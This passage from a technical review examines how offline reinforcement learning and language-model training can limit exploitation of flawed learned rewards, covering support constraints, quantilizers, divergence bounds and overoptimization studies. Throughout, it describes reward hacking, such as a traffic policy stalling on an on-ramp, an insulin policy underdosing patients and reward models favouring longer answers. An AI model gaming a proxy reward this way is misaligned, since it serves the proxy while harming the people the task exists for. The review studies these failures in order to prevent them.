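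Singh and colleagues illustrate the argument with a 24 × 16 grid maze of narrow hallways and wide rooms. The recorded moves mostly lead toward the goal in the hallways, where a wrong move hits a wall, but many of those in the rooms don't. They tried advantage-weighted regression and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers Q for actions the policy favors and raises it for recorded ones. Both got stuck, even after tuning on real trials, because they copied the aimless moves in the rooms. With weaker settings, the policies hit the hallway walls. The paper also proves that when the required departure from the data varies greatly between states, even the best single penalty strength may allow little improvement at a given level of safety.

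The proposed remedy, ReDS, changes how CQL treats recorded actions. An additional policy learns to find actions that are common in the data but have low estimated value, and training lowers Q for those as well. The main policy can then avoid these actions in the rooms, while Q stays low for unrecorded actions everywhere. ReDS reached the goal in 80% of attempts.

A larger test of ReDS used newly collected data from a simulated four-legged robot in medium and large mazes. In the "noisy" datasets, the randomness of the recorded actions differed from region to region. In the "biased" datasets, the robot favored certain directions in certain regions. Unevenness, measured as the standard deviation across states of the divergence between a fixed policy and the data, was 18 for the noisy data, 9 for the biased data and 2 for the standard datasets. On the noisy data, ReDS raised CQL's score from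 55 to 73 in the medium maze and from 42 to 53 in the large one. On the biased data, the score went from 73 to 74 in the medium maze and fell from 50 to 45 in the large one.

Experiments with a robot arm controlled from images showed a similar pattern. The success rate rose from 6.5% to 15.1% at picking up and placing objects, and from 6.1% to 23.1% on a hard sorting task. On an easier sorting task with much less uneven data, it stayed at about 31%.

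This is fairly good evidence that uneven variability matters, since the gains were largest where variability was uneven. But the data contained true rewards, and Singh and colleagues used true performance to select the best version of each policy. Support constraints also didn't always do well. BEAR and another existing method that they class as a support constraint scored zero on all four new maze datasets.

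ReDS also needs accurate values to separate bad recorded actions from good ones. With the learned reward in the truck example, it would lower Q mainly for staying in the lane and hardly at all for using the shoulder.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies on standard benchmarks mostly favor loosening the constraint. The table gives total scores on nine walking and running datasets and six maze datasets, where 100 per dataset is roughly expert performance.

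| Method | What limits the policy | Nine locomotion datasets | Six maze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | cloning penalty | 677 | 120 |
| BCQ | candidates from a generative model | 648 | 143 |
| BEAR | kernel distance | 309 | 142 |
| IQL | values from recorded actions only | 692 | 392 |
| SPOT | average log-density | 773 | 360 |
| OSC | density threshold | 818 | 374 |
| ANQ | distance from a recorded action | 808 | 442 |
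| ACPO | adjustable mixture | 803 | 432 |

The OSC figures come from Gao and colleagues, and those for ANQ and the five older methods come from Mao and colleagues. The gaps between the newest methods on the locomotion tasks are too small to rank them, but the gap between these methods and TD3+BC is clear, especially in the mazes, where a policy has to combine good parts of different recordings.

Mao and colleagues' own method, ANQ, allows any action within a certain distance of a recorded one, which approximates a support constraint without a density model. The permitted distance is larger around recorded actions with low estimated value, so the policy searches more widely where the data look poor. On mixtures of random and expert data, ANQ generally beat SPOT, CQL and IQL, and its lead grew as the share of expert data fell. Mao and colleagues attribute SPOT's difficulties on these mixtures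 to its density model, which has to represent two very different kinds of behavior. If the reward were wrong, however, ANQ would search most widely around good actions that the reward underrates.

ACPO comes from Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*. They show that support constraints, KL penalties and cloning all fit one formula:

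π\*(a|s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a)/α ) · π_ref(a|s)^k

Here α sets how random the policy is, and k sets how heavily the reference probabilities are weighted. At k = 1, this is the KL-penalized policy with β = α. At k = 0, the reference matters only through its support, and a very large k leads to cloning. In the truck example with α = 1, the expected true reward is 0.616 at k = 2, 0.679 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 0.5 and −1.50 at k = 0. Lowering k from 1 to 0 replaces the penalty with a support constraint, which removes the factor of 0.001 that had kept the shoulder rare.

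ACPO adjusts k during training to keep the average log-density of the policy's actions above a chosen minimum. On six datasets it beat versions with k fixed at 0, at 1 and near cloning. On seven datasets that imitate industrial and medical control problems, it scored 512, against 449 for TD3+BC and 435 for plain cloning, but each dataset had only three runs and the results varied widely between them. The constraint usually tightened early in training and then relaxed. Han and colleagues attribute the relaxation to more reliable value estimates. But the adjustment rule uses only the log-density, so we can't conclude from the relaxation that the value estimates were right, let alone that a learned reward was.

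Two of these studies also show how much performance depends on the density model. When Gao and colleagues replaced OSC's diffusion model with the simpler kind that SPOT uses, performance dropped in many tasks. Han and colleagues found that on two walking datasets this simpler model overestimated the density of actions with added noise, which weakened the constraint and lowered scores. All of these benchmarks supply the true reward, so they offer no direct evidence about errors in a learned one.

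### One bad example can be enough

A support constraint can be dangerous if the learned reward is wrong. The driving log used by Guillen-Perez contains about 18 million steps, so a mistake that drivers make once in a million steps would appear in it about 18 times. A constraint that allows every recorded action would let the policy make that mistake whenever a similar situation came up, and the policy would make it every time if its learned reward were even slightly higher than that of the other allowed actions. Under a KL penalty, an action this rare would become common only if its learned reward were higher by many times β.

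Collecting more data can therefore make the problem worse, because a larger log contains more kinds of mistake. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) reach the related conclusion that wider coverage improves the best policy training can find with the true reward, but can also make training more sensitive to a wrong one. Where staying within the data did protect against a wrong reward, nearly every policy that stayed within it was good.

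Raising the threshold removes rare skill along with rare mistakes. At ε = 0.01, the policy can't learn a better way of merging that only one driver in two hundred uses. The constraint can't distinguish this maneuver from an equally rare mistake; only the learned reward could, and it may be wrong.

### Quantilizers limit how far any action can be amplified

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper called *Quantilizers*, chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the reference policy's behavior. For a single decision, it works as follows:

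1. Rank the actions by learned reward, highest first.
2. Go down the list until the reference probabilities add up to q, counting only part of the last action if necessary.
3. Sample from this group in proportion to the reference probabilities.

The group has total probability q, so rescaling it to sum to 1 divides each probability by q. An action wholly inside the group gets π_ref(a)/q, one on the boundary gets less, and all others get zero. So for every action,

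π_q(a) ≤ π_ref(a) / q

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that an action does, which nobody has to know. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over the actions gives

Σₐ π_q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σₐ π_ref(a)·c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, however wrong the learned reward is, because the bound doesn't depend on that reward. Among all policies that give no action more than 1/q times its reference probability, none has a higher expected learned reward, because the quantilizer gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as this cap allows before giving any to lower-scoring ones.

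In the truck example, the results are:

| q | Stay in lane | Overtake | Shoulder | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.647 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.598 | 0.002 | 0.794 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.970 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The quantilizer beats the reference policy over a wide range of q. At q = 0.3, its KL divergence from the reference is 1.20, almost three times that of the KL-penalized policy at β = 0.5, but it takes the dangerous action, using the shoulder, about 27 times less often.

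Without its adjustment step, BCQ with N candidates chooses a given action with at most N times its reference probability, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. For discrete actions, a support threshold ε also caps this multiple, at 1/ε. But matching the cap of a quantilizer with q = 0.3 would require a threshold of 0.3, which would exclude overtaking.

A quantilizer limits benefits in the same way as harm. At q = 0.1, it can make an action at most 10 times as likely, so an excellent action with a reference probability of 0.001 can't exceed 0.01. The bound also offers little protection if the demonstrators already do a lot of damage, and it weakens when decisions come in sequence. If a crash takes three unusual actions in a row, a quantilizer that acts separately at each step could make the crash up to 1,000 times as likely. Ranking whole recorded drives would restore the cap of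 10, but it would also favor drives that went well only by luck.

Ryan Carey's 2019 paper *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* tested quantilization on modified versions of two simulated control tasks and the Atari game Video Pinball. For Video Pinball, the demonstrations came from human play. Quantilization outperformed the alternatives. Carey also argued that it has the best guaranteed performance when the demonstrations are adequate and the stand-in reward overestimates how well the policy does. If the stand-in reward underestimates performance, either pure imitation or full optimization has the better guarantee. Because the experimenter specified both the flawed reward and the true one, the tests show how quantilization handles a known kind of error but don't establish that it handles the errors a reward inferred from a log might contain.

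## Why should closeness limit exploitation, and does it in practice?

A quantilizer limits harm by capping how much more often it takes any given action than the reference policy does. Similar reasoning bounds how misleading a learned reward can become as the policy moves away from the reference, but this bound also depends on how wrong the learned reward is on the reference policy's own behavior.

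### A bound from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

Let Δ(s, a) be the learned reward minus the true reward. Let ρ_ref and ρ be the occupancy measures of the reference policy and the new policy, and let w = ρ/ρ_ref be their ratio at each state-action pair. The root-mean-square error on reference behavior is

e = √( Σ ρ_ref·Δ² )

The learned reward misjudges the new policy's average reward by

Σ ρ·Δ = Σ ρ_ref·w·Δ

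By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-squares. So

|Σ ρ·Δ| ≤ √( Σ ρ_ref·w² ) · √( Σ ρ_ref·Δ² ) = e · √(1 + χ²)

Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which equals the average of the ratio w under the new policy minus 1. With e = 0.1, the error in the new policy's average reward is at most 0.2 at a divergence of 3 and at most 1.0 at a divergence of 99. For discounted returns, both error bounds are larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

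Exploitation concerns gains over the reference policy, and a small change gives a bound on those. Let σ be the standard deviation of Δ on reference behavior. Then

true gain ≥ learned gain − σ·√χ²

A designer who knew σ could be sure of a real improvement whenever the learned gain exceeded σ·√χ².

In the truck example, the learned reward's only error is on the hard shoulder, which it overrates by 5 and which the reference policy uses once in a thousand decisions. That makes e = √(0.001 × 25) = 0.158. For the KL-penalized policies in the earlier table, the bound compares with the actual error as follows:

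| β | Chi-squared divergence | Bound on the error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.160 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.169 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.475 | 0.447 |
| 0.25 | 779 | 4.417 | 4.417 |

The bound is loose by a factor of ten at β = 2 and almost exact at β = 0.25. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when w is proportional to Δ, which means the policy has increased each action's probability in proportion to how much the reward overrates that action. A policy that has moved most of its probability to the one overrated action comes very close to this, so hard optimization can bring a policy close to the bound's worst case.

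The table also shows how weakly KL penalizes rare actions. Between the first row and the last, the KL divergence rose only from 0.008 to 5.8, while the chi-squared divergence rose from 0.02 to 779. KL also gives a bound if the errors on reference behavior follow a bell curve: the learned reward can then overstate the gain by at most σ·√(2·KL). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same step to limit how much true reward a policy can gain. In the truck example at β = 0.25, this formula would allow an overstatement of at most 0.54, but the actual overstatement is 4.41. The formula fails there because the error is 0 for 999 decisions in a thousand and 5 for the other one, which is far from a bell curve. Heavy-tailed errors can be worse still.

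### Demonstrations don't reveal the error

Everything above depends on e or σ, and a log of demonstrations doesn't contain either. People who train language models on human preferences can at least set aside some labeled comparisons and check how often the reward model agrees with them. A driving log has states and actions but no scores. A designer can hold out some of the drives and check whether the learned reward explains them, but this only tests whether the reward is compatible with the demonstrator's choices, and many wrong rewards are also compatible with those choices.

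There is also no reason to assume that e is small on the data. But a large e isn't proof of danger, because some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rescaling the true reward, for example, can make e large without changing which behavior is best. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is any function of the state, can also make e large. Over a whole drive, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the drive began, so every policy keeps its rank.

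Other errors are small but still do damage. Suppose a designer applies maximum-entropy inference to the truck decision, with a weight of 1 on randomness. For a single decision, this sets each action's reward to the logarithm of its frequency, plus a constant. Staying in the lane then scores 0.85 higher than overtaking, because the drivers did it more often. Overtaking is actually better by 0.5, but the drivers were too timid, and the inference method cannot distinguish timidity from preference. A policy trained on this reward with a KL penalty at β = 1 stays in the lane 85% of the time, and its true reward drops from 0.647 to 0.577 while its learned reward rises. This is exploitation by the definition used so far, even though the chi-squared divergence is only 0.10 and the two actions involved are the most common in the data.

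What remains of the guarantee is weaker but not empty. Closeness still limits how much an error can grow. At a divergence of 3, the learned reward's error is at most double its error on reference behavior, whatever that was. Applying the same inequality to the true reward gives a second result that doesn't involve the learned reward at all. If true rewards lie in a range of width R, their standard deviation is at most R/2, so

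true average reward of the policy ≥ true average reward of the reference − (R/2)·√χ²

With rewards between −1 and 1 and a divergence of 0.04, the policy can lose at most 0.2, even if the learned reward was drawn at random. This bound holds because the new policy does nearly the same things as the old one, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. It also loosens quickly as divergence grows. At a divergence of 4, it allows a loss of 2, which is the whole reward range. The bound of Yue and colleagues on the gap to the demonstrator is of the same kind. To guarantee improvement, we need to know something about how the learned and true rewards relate on reference behavior, and offline we have to assume it. This could be σ or, for a theorem covered in the next section, the correlation between the two rewards.

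### Overoptimization curves from language models

To measure exploitation, researchers need a true reward to compare against. The best-known measurements come from language models trained online on preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward, and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

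In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the fitted curves were

best-of-n:  gold score = d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning:  gold score = d·(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). The best-of-n formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

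If the proxy differed from the gold reward only by independent bell-shaped noise, optimizing it would waste some effort on the noise but never lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall in the gold score mostly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Staying close can reduce that kind of error, but it does little about the noise, which wastes some of the optimization at any distance.

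They ran nearly all of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but compared several penalty strengths in one experiment. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence. This fits the theory, since the KL-penalized optimum has the highest learned reward of any policy at its distance. But the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL, and those with a stronger penalty stopped earlier on it. The penalty was therefore equivalent to early stopping in this experiment, though they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

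If that is right in general, how much a penalty helps depends on how well the designer knows where to stop. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they had the gold model. A designer cannot take a safe distance from another method, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to get the same effect. Gao and colleagues also estimated how much it would help to retrain the proxy on fresh labels as the policy moves, which a fixed log does not allow. Under simplifying assumptions, retraining k times adds b·d·log k to the final gold score.

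### What later measurements changed

Some newer methods train a policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in true reward with these methods, using as a stand-in how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the human-written ones in the dataset. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse. Because these methods learn from recorded comparisons, this study is closer to the offline setting than the 2022 experiments, although the data still contain explicit judgments of which answer is better.

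Aouad and colleagues address a question that the 2022 study left open, namely how far a given amount of data allows the policy to move. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the policy learns about them only from M comparisons. Whatever the training method, the policy's gain is at most

s·√( 2·min{ KL, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2·log m) standard deviations above the mean. Past a KL divergence of roughly log(pM), moving further can't raise the ceiling. They recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data.

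Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. A line in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3%, and one in M 57.1%. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. These results are strong evidence that the peak rises very slowly with data. Ignoring p and the constants, the theory implies that 500 times as many comparisons support about twice the KL divergence and 1.4 times the gain.

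Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from the reference policy and never trained a policy, so their results don't cover errors that arise during training. The fits also concern only the height of the peak, while the advice about the KL budget comes from the theory. That theory gives a ceiling on gains but doesn't predict how far the true reward falls once the policy has gone too far. The rule doesn't carry over directly to a demonstration log, which has no count corresponding to M, but it is still a reason to doubt that a log ten times larger would justify a much weaker constraint.

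### Errors that are common in the data

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied a fault much like the one with the timid drivers, but that occurs in ordinary data. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn to overrate length. The study's standard reward model agreed with the raters 86.8% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, and 39.3% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one.

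The researchers optimized a 7-billion-parameter language model against this reward online, with KL weights from 0.0025 to 0.02. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the initial model on 300 prompts. The *win score* was 50 plus 100 times the difference between the shares of wins and losses, so 50 means parity. A larger KL weight prevented answers from growing too long, but the policy also stayed closer to the initial model and had a worse win score. When the researchers capped the size of the reward, the KL weight made little difference for policies whose answers stayed near the initial length.

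Some of the lost win score may not have been a real loss, because GPT-4 is also biased toward long answers. Chen and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal length. They also trained a reward model with two outputs, pushed everything related to length into one, and discarded that output. At the same length, policies trained on the other output had higher win scores than policies tuned with reward caps and length penalties, and human raters preferred them too. A KL penalty can't separate length from quality in this way, because longer answers and better answers are both a short distance from the initial model and the penalty holds back both.

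Keeping the policy close to its most recent version did somewhat better. The training algorithm, PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy, and tightening this limit raised win scores by around 2.5 points at a given length, at least without the cap on rewards. Gao and colleagues had also noticed that PPO's built-in limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and said they didn't know why.

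### Evidence from rewards learned offline

For rewards learned offline, the obvious experiment is to keep the learned reward fixed, remove the constraint, and measure how much true performance drops. Two studies come close to this experiment, but neither includes it in its main results.

In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) learned a reward from ranked recordings, used it to label the whole dataset, and trained a policy with TD3+BC at its default constraint strength. They also varied the reward and the constraint one at a time. The table gives total scores on the same scale as the earlier benchmarks. Fisher-BRC, another offline algorithm, regularizes the critic.

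| Method | Reward | Twelve locomotion datasets | Twelve robot-hand datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | none | 583 | 707 |
| TD3+BC | learned | 1,017 | 128 |
| TD3+BC | true | 992 | 124 |
| TD3+BC | constant | 436 | 23 |
| TD3+BC | random | 300 | 38 |
| IQL | learned | 941 | 588 |
| Fisher-BRC | learned | 982 | 38 |

On the locomotion tasks, the learned reward did as well as the true one. But this was an easy test for a learned reward, because the rankings came from the true returns and, for each dataset, the researchers reported results for the best of several amounts of ranking data.

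The rows with meaningless rewards are more relevant to exploitation. With a random reward, training on expert data scored 14 for a hopping robot, compared with 112 for plain cloning, and 14 for a running robot, compared with 105. A random reward should have done little harm on this data if the cloning term reliably held the policy near the demonstrator. TD3+BC's scaling rule is probably part of the reason it did. The rule divides by the average size of the Q-values, which should have been small because the random rewards averaged zero, so any noise in the Q-values would have been given a large weight. But a random reward wasn't always harmful. On mediocre data from the hopping robot, training with one scored 49, compared with 30 for cloning, which agrees with the finding of Li, Misra and colleagues that offline training can tolerate badly wrong rewards on some datasets.

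On the robot-hand tasks, plain cloning beat every alternative, and the choice of constraint mattered far more than the choice of reward. With the same learned reward, IQL scored 588 and TD3+BC 128. TD3+BC did just as badly with the true reward, so this gap doesn't show that IQL prevented exploitation of the learned one. TD3+BC probably scored low because of poor value estimates or a cloning term too weak for these tasks.

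CLARE, a method from Yue and colleagues, builds caution into the reward by raising it on recorded behavior where the environment model seems accurate and lowering it on behavior that the policy produces inside the model. A threshold sets how much uncertainty about the model the method allows. In tests with 10,000 recorded expert steps, stricter thresholds gave better performance, though the best value differed between tasks.

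Another version learned the reward in the ordinary way and trained the policy with COMBO, an existing offline algorithm with pessimistic value estimates. Across twelve combinations of robot and data, its scores ranged from −525 to 114, while CLARE's ranged from 1,114 to 4,991. This supports the warning that conservative value estimates don't make a learned reward safe. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards, though, because the two methods also learned different rewards.

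CLARE's policy update also includes a KL term that pulls the policy toward recorded actions. Yue and colleagues say the term has no theoretical guarantee and that they kept it because it speeds up training. Removing the term wouldn't show what an unconstrained policy does, because most of the constraint would remain. CLARE also penalizes the square of the reward while inferring it, and they note that a penalty of this form is equivalent to a chi-squared penalty on the distance between the policy's occupancy measure and the data's.

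## Should closeness be measured on actions or on the states a policy visits?

The bounds in the previous section compare occupancy measures, so they depend on both the states a policy reaches and the actions it takes there. Cloning terms and most KL penalties compare only actions, one state at a time. Two policies can differ very little by that comparison and still reach very different states, because small differences in action can accumulate.

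### A small steering bias

Suppose a car is y centimeters to the right of its usual line. Ten times a second, the reference policy shifts it sideways by a random amount with mean −0.02·y and standard deviation 2 cm, so on average a shift corrects 2% of the offset. In the long run, the offset follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 cm.

Now suppose the learned reward is slightly too high on the right side of the lane, and the optimized policy adds 0.4 cm to the mean of every shift. By the formula for two bell curves of equal width, the KL divergence between the policies' actions is 0.4²/(2·2²) = 0.02 in every state. But the car drifts right until the correction balances the bias at 20 cm, covering most of that distance within nine seconds. If a wheel crosses the edge of the road at an offset of 30 cm, the reference policy has a wheel over the edge 0.14% of the time,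 and the optimized policy 16%.

The KL divergence between the occupancy measures does reflect the drift. It splits exactly into two parts:

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ref) = KL between the states visited + average KL between the actions in those states

Here the sum is 1.98 + 0.02 = 2.00, a hundred times the action divergence alone. A penalty on actions comes to 0.02β for the drift, the same as for an equally large change in actions that leads to no new states, such as running the wipers a little more often. A β large enough to stop the drift would therefore block many harmless changes. A penalty on occupancy is 2β for the drift but only 0.02β for the wipers.

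TD3+BC's cloning term is weaker still in this respect, because it compares actions only in recorded states and so provides no comparison once the car has drifted somewhere the log doesn't cover.

### When the two measures agree

In a single-step problem, the policy doesn't affect which state it faces, so the two measures coincide. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that this covers the usual way of training a chatbot, where the prompt is the state and the whole reply is one action. Designers can also treat each token (a word or part of one) as an action and the text so far as the state. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the per-token KL divergences.

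The overoptimization curves in the previous section come from chatbots, where a penalty on actions is equivalent to a penalty on occupancy. They are a poor guide to driving, where many sequences of actions lead to the same state and other road users add randomness. There, the occupancy KL can lie anywhere between the average per-step action KL and the discounted sum, which is a hundred times larger when γ is 0.99. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this equivalence to fail for language models as well, once training includes multi-turn conversations or tool use.

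### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues consider a flawed reward a reasonable stand-in, or *proxy*, for the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount on pairs the reference policy never visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

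Let σ_learned and σ_true be the standard deviations of the two rewards on reference behavior. Their theorem says that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ learned gain / σ_learned − √( (1 − r²)·χ² ) ]

where the gains are in average reward and χ² compares occupancy measures, as before. The proof takes the same route as the bound in the previous section. Shift and rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on reference behavior. The learned reward minus r times the true reward then has variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of this difference under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

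The earlier bound needed the size of the reward's error. This one needs only the correlation, so multiplying the learned reward by ten changes nothing. In the truck example, r is 0.79, and the theorem gives the following for the KL-penalized policies:

| β | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | −0.135 | −0.126 |
| 0.25 | −2.63 | −2.31 |

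A designer who knew r could have rejected the two harmful policies without observing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper version by finding the worst true reward with a given correlation to the learned one. In the truck example, their version gives the actual gain exactly, but only because there are just three actions, which leaves the true reward little room to vary.

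The theorem applies only if the policy does nothing that the reference never does, since χ² is otherwise infinite. Even then, it may not guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which some policy improves on the reference under both rewards, yet the guaranteed gain is zero or less for every policy.

A bigger difficulty with a reward inferred from demonstrations is that nobody knows the correlation r. Laidlaw and colleagues show that r must be close to 1 if the learned reward has a small squared error on reference behavior, but that helps only when people have scored the recorded behavior. The reward inferred from the timid drivers in the previous section was higher for staying behind the truck. Its correlation is −0.68, so it isn't a proxy by this definition.

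### Why a penalty on actions gives no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty can fail if it is an increasing function of a divergence averaged over the states the policy visits. The result covers every divergence in the family that includes KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty and any given level of proxy correlation, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference.

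Put roughly in driving terms, their construction has a car that usually starts in its lane. At each step it may move onto the shoulder, where it must stay. The true reward is 1 in the lane and −1 on the shoulder, and the learned reward swaps these values. The two rewards agree in the task's other states, which keeps their overall correlation positive. The reference policy moves onto the shoulder with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy does so with twice that probability.

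With γ = 0.99, these probabilities are 1% and 2%. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions in the lane is only 0.004, but the share of time spent in the lane rather than on the shoulder falls from a half to a third. As γ approaches 1, the action divergence shrinks toward zero while the shares hardly change, so with a long enough horizon the penalty is smaller than the gain in learned reward.

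In this proof, the designer fixes the penalty before the horizon is chosen, so a penalty designed for one known horizon might still offer a guarantee.

### Testing it on five tasks

Nobody can compute a neural network policy's occupancy measure directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio with a second network, called a discriminator. Each round of their algorithm, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), has five steps:

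1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect the state-action pairs each one visits.
2. Train the discriminator to tell which policy a pair came from. With enough training, its output approaches log(ρ/ρ_ref).
3. Estimate χ² as the average of ρ/ρ_ref − 1 over the current policy's pairs.
4. Subtract (β/√χ²)·(ρ/ρ_ref) from the learned reward of each pair.
5. Update the policy on the adjusted reward with PPO.

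The penalty in the fourth step comes from differentiating β·√χ², the distance term that the theorem suggests. The theorem also implies a value for β that depends on r.

They tested it on four tasks that run over many steps, each with a hand-written proxy, and on one chatbot:

- In the traffic task, automated cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward favors short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the policy stopped on the on-ramp indefinitely, so that highway traffic never had to slow down for merging cars.
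- In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In the glucose task, the policy doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients. The true reward measures health risk, and the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.
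- For the chatbot, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

The reference policies for traffic, glucose and the pandemic were behavior clones, so these tasks resemble learning from demonstrations more closely than most tests of reward hacking do. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

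| Penalty on | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| nothing | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| states, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| states, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
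| state-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| state-action pairs, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| (trained on true reward) | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The same mechanism appears in glucose control as in the steering example. A policy whose actions stayed close to the reference tended to give slightly less insulin each time, and the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 strengths of the action KL penalty, the largest 20,000 times the smallest, and none produced a policy that beat the reference. Penalizing divergence in the state-action pairs the policy visits closed most of the performance gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward.

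Penalties on state-action pairs beat the corresponding penalties on actions in all four of the longer tasks. Penalties on states alone were less reliable, and on the traffic task the chi-squared version hardly improved on the reference policy. On the pandemic task, every method performed far worse than a policy trained on the true reward.

All of these policies trained online, and for each penalty the table shows the strength with the highest true reward. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward would do worse, perhaps much worse. In the glucose task, the chi-squared penalty on state-action pairs beat the reference at only three of seven strengths. At the largest strength it scored −113.3, well below the reference, even though a very strong penalty should return the reference policy. Errors in the estimated penalty probably explain this. In traffic, halving the best strength kept the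 median at −1.35, but the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.06 to 30, so some runs must have gone badly wrong.

Liu and colleagues retested ORPO on the five tasks and found that its discriminator was weak because it received only a few updates in each round. The policy kept visiting some state-action pairs that the reference never visits, where the penalty should have been largest. Training the discriminator longer reduced these visits considerably and improved the worst-case results. They also prove a bound in which the error of the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data. On the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no pairs outside the reference's visits, though they acknowledge that it may have missed rare ones.

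### Chi-squared and rare behavior

Chi-squared grows with the probability ratio itself and KL only with its logarithm, and this changes the form of the best policy. For a single decision with a penalty of β·χ², it is

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) · [ 1 + (r(a) − r̄)/(2β) ]

where r̄ is the reference policy's average learned reward. (If a bracket would be negative, that action gets zero probability and the others adjust.) The multiplier grows in a straight line with the learned reward, whereas under KL it grows exponentially.

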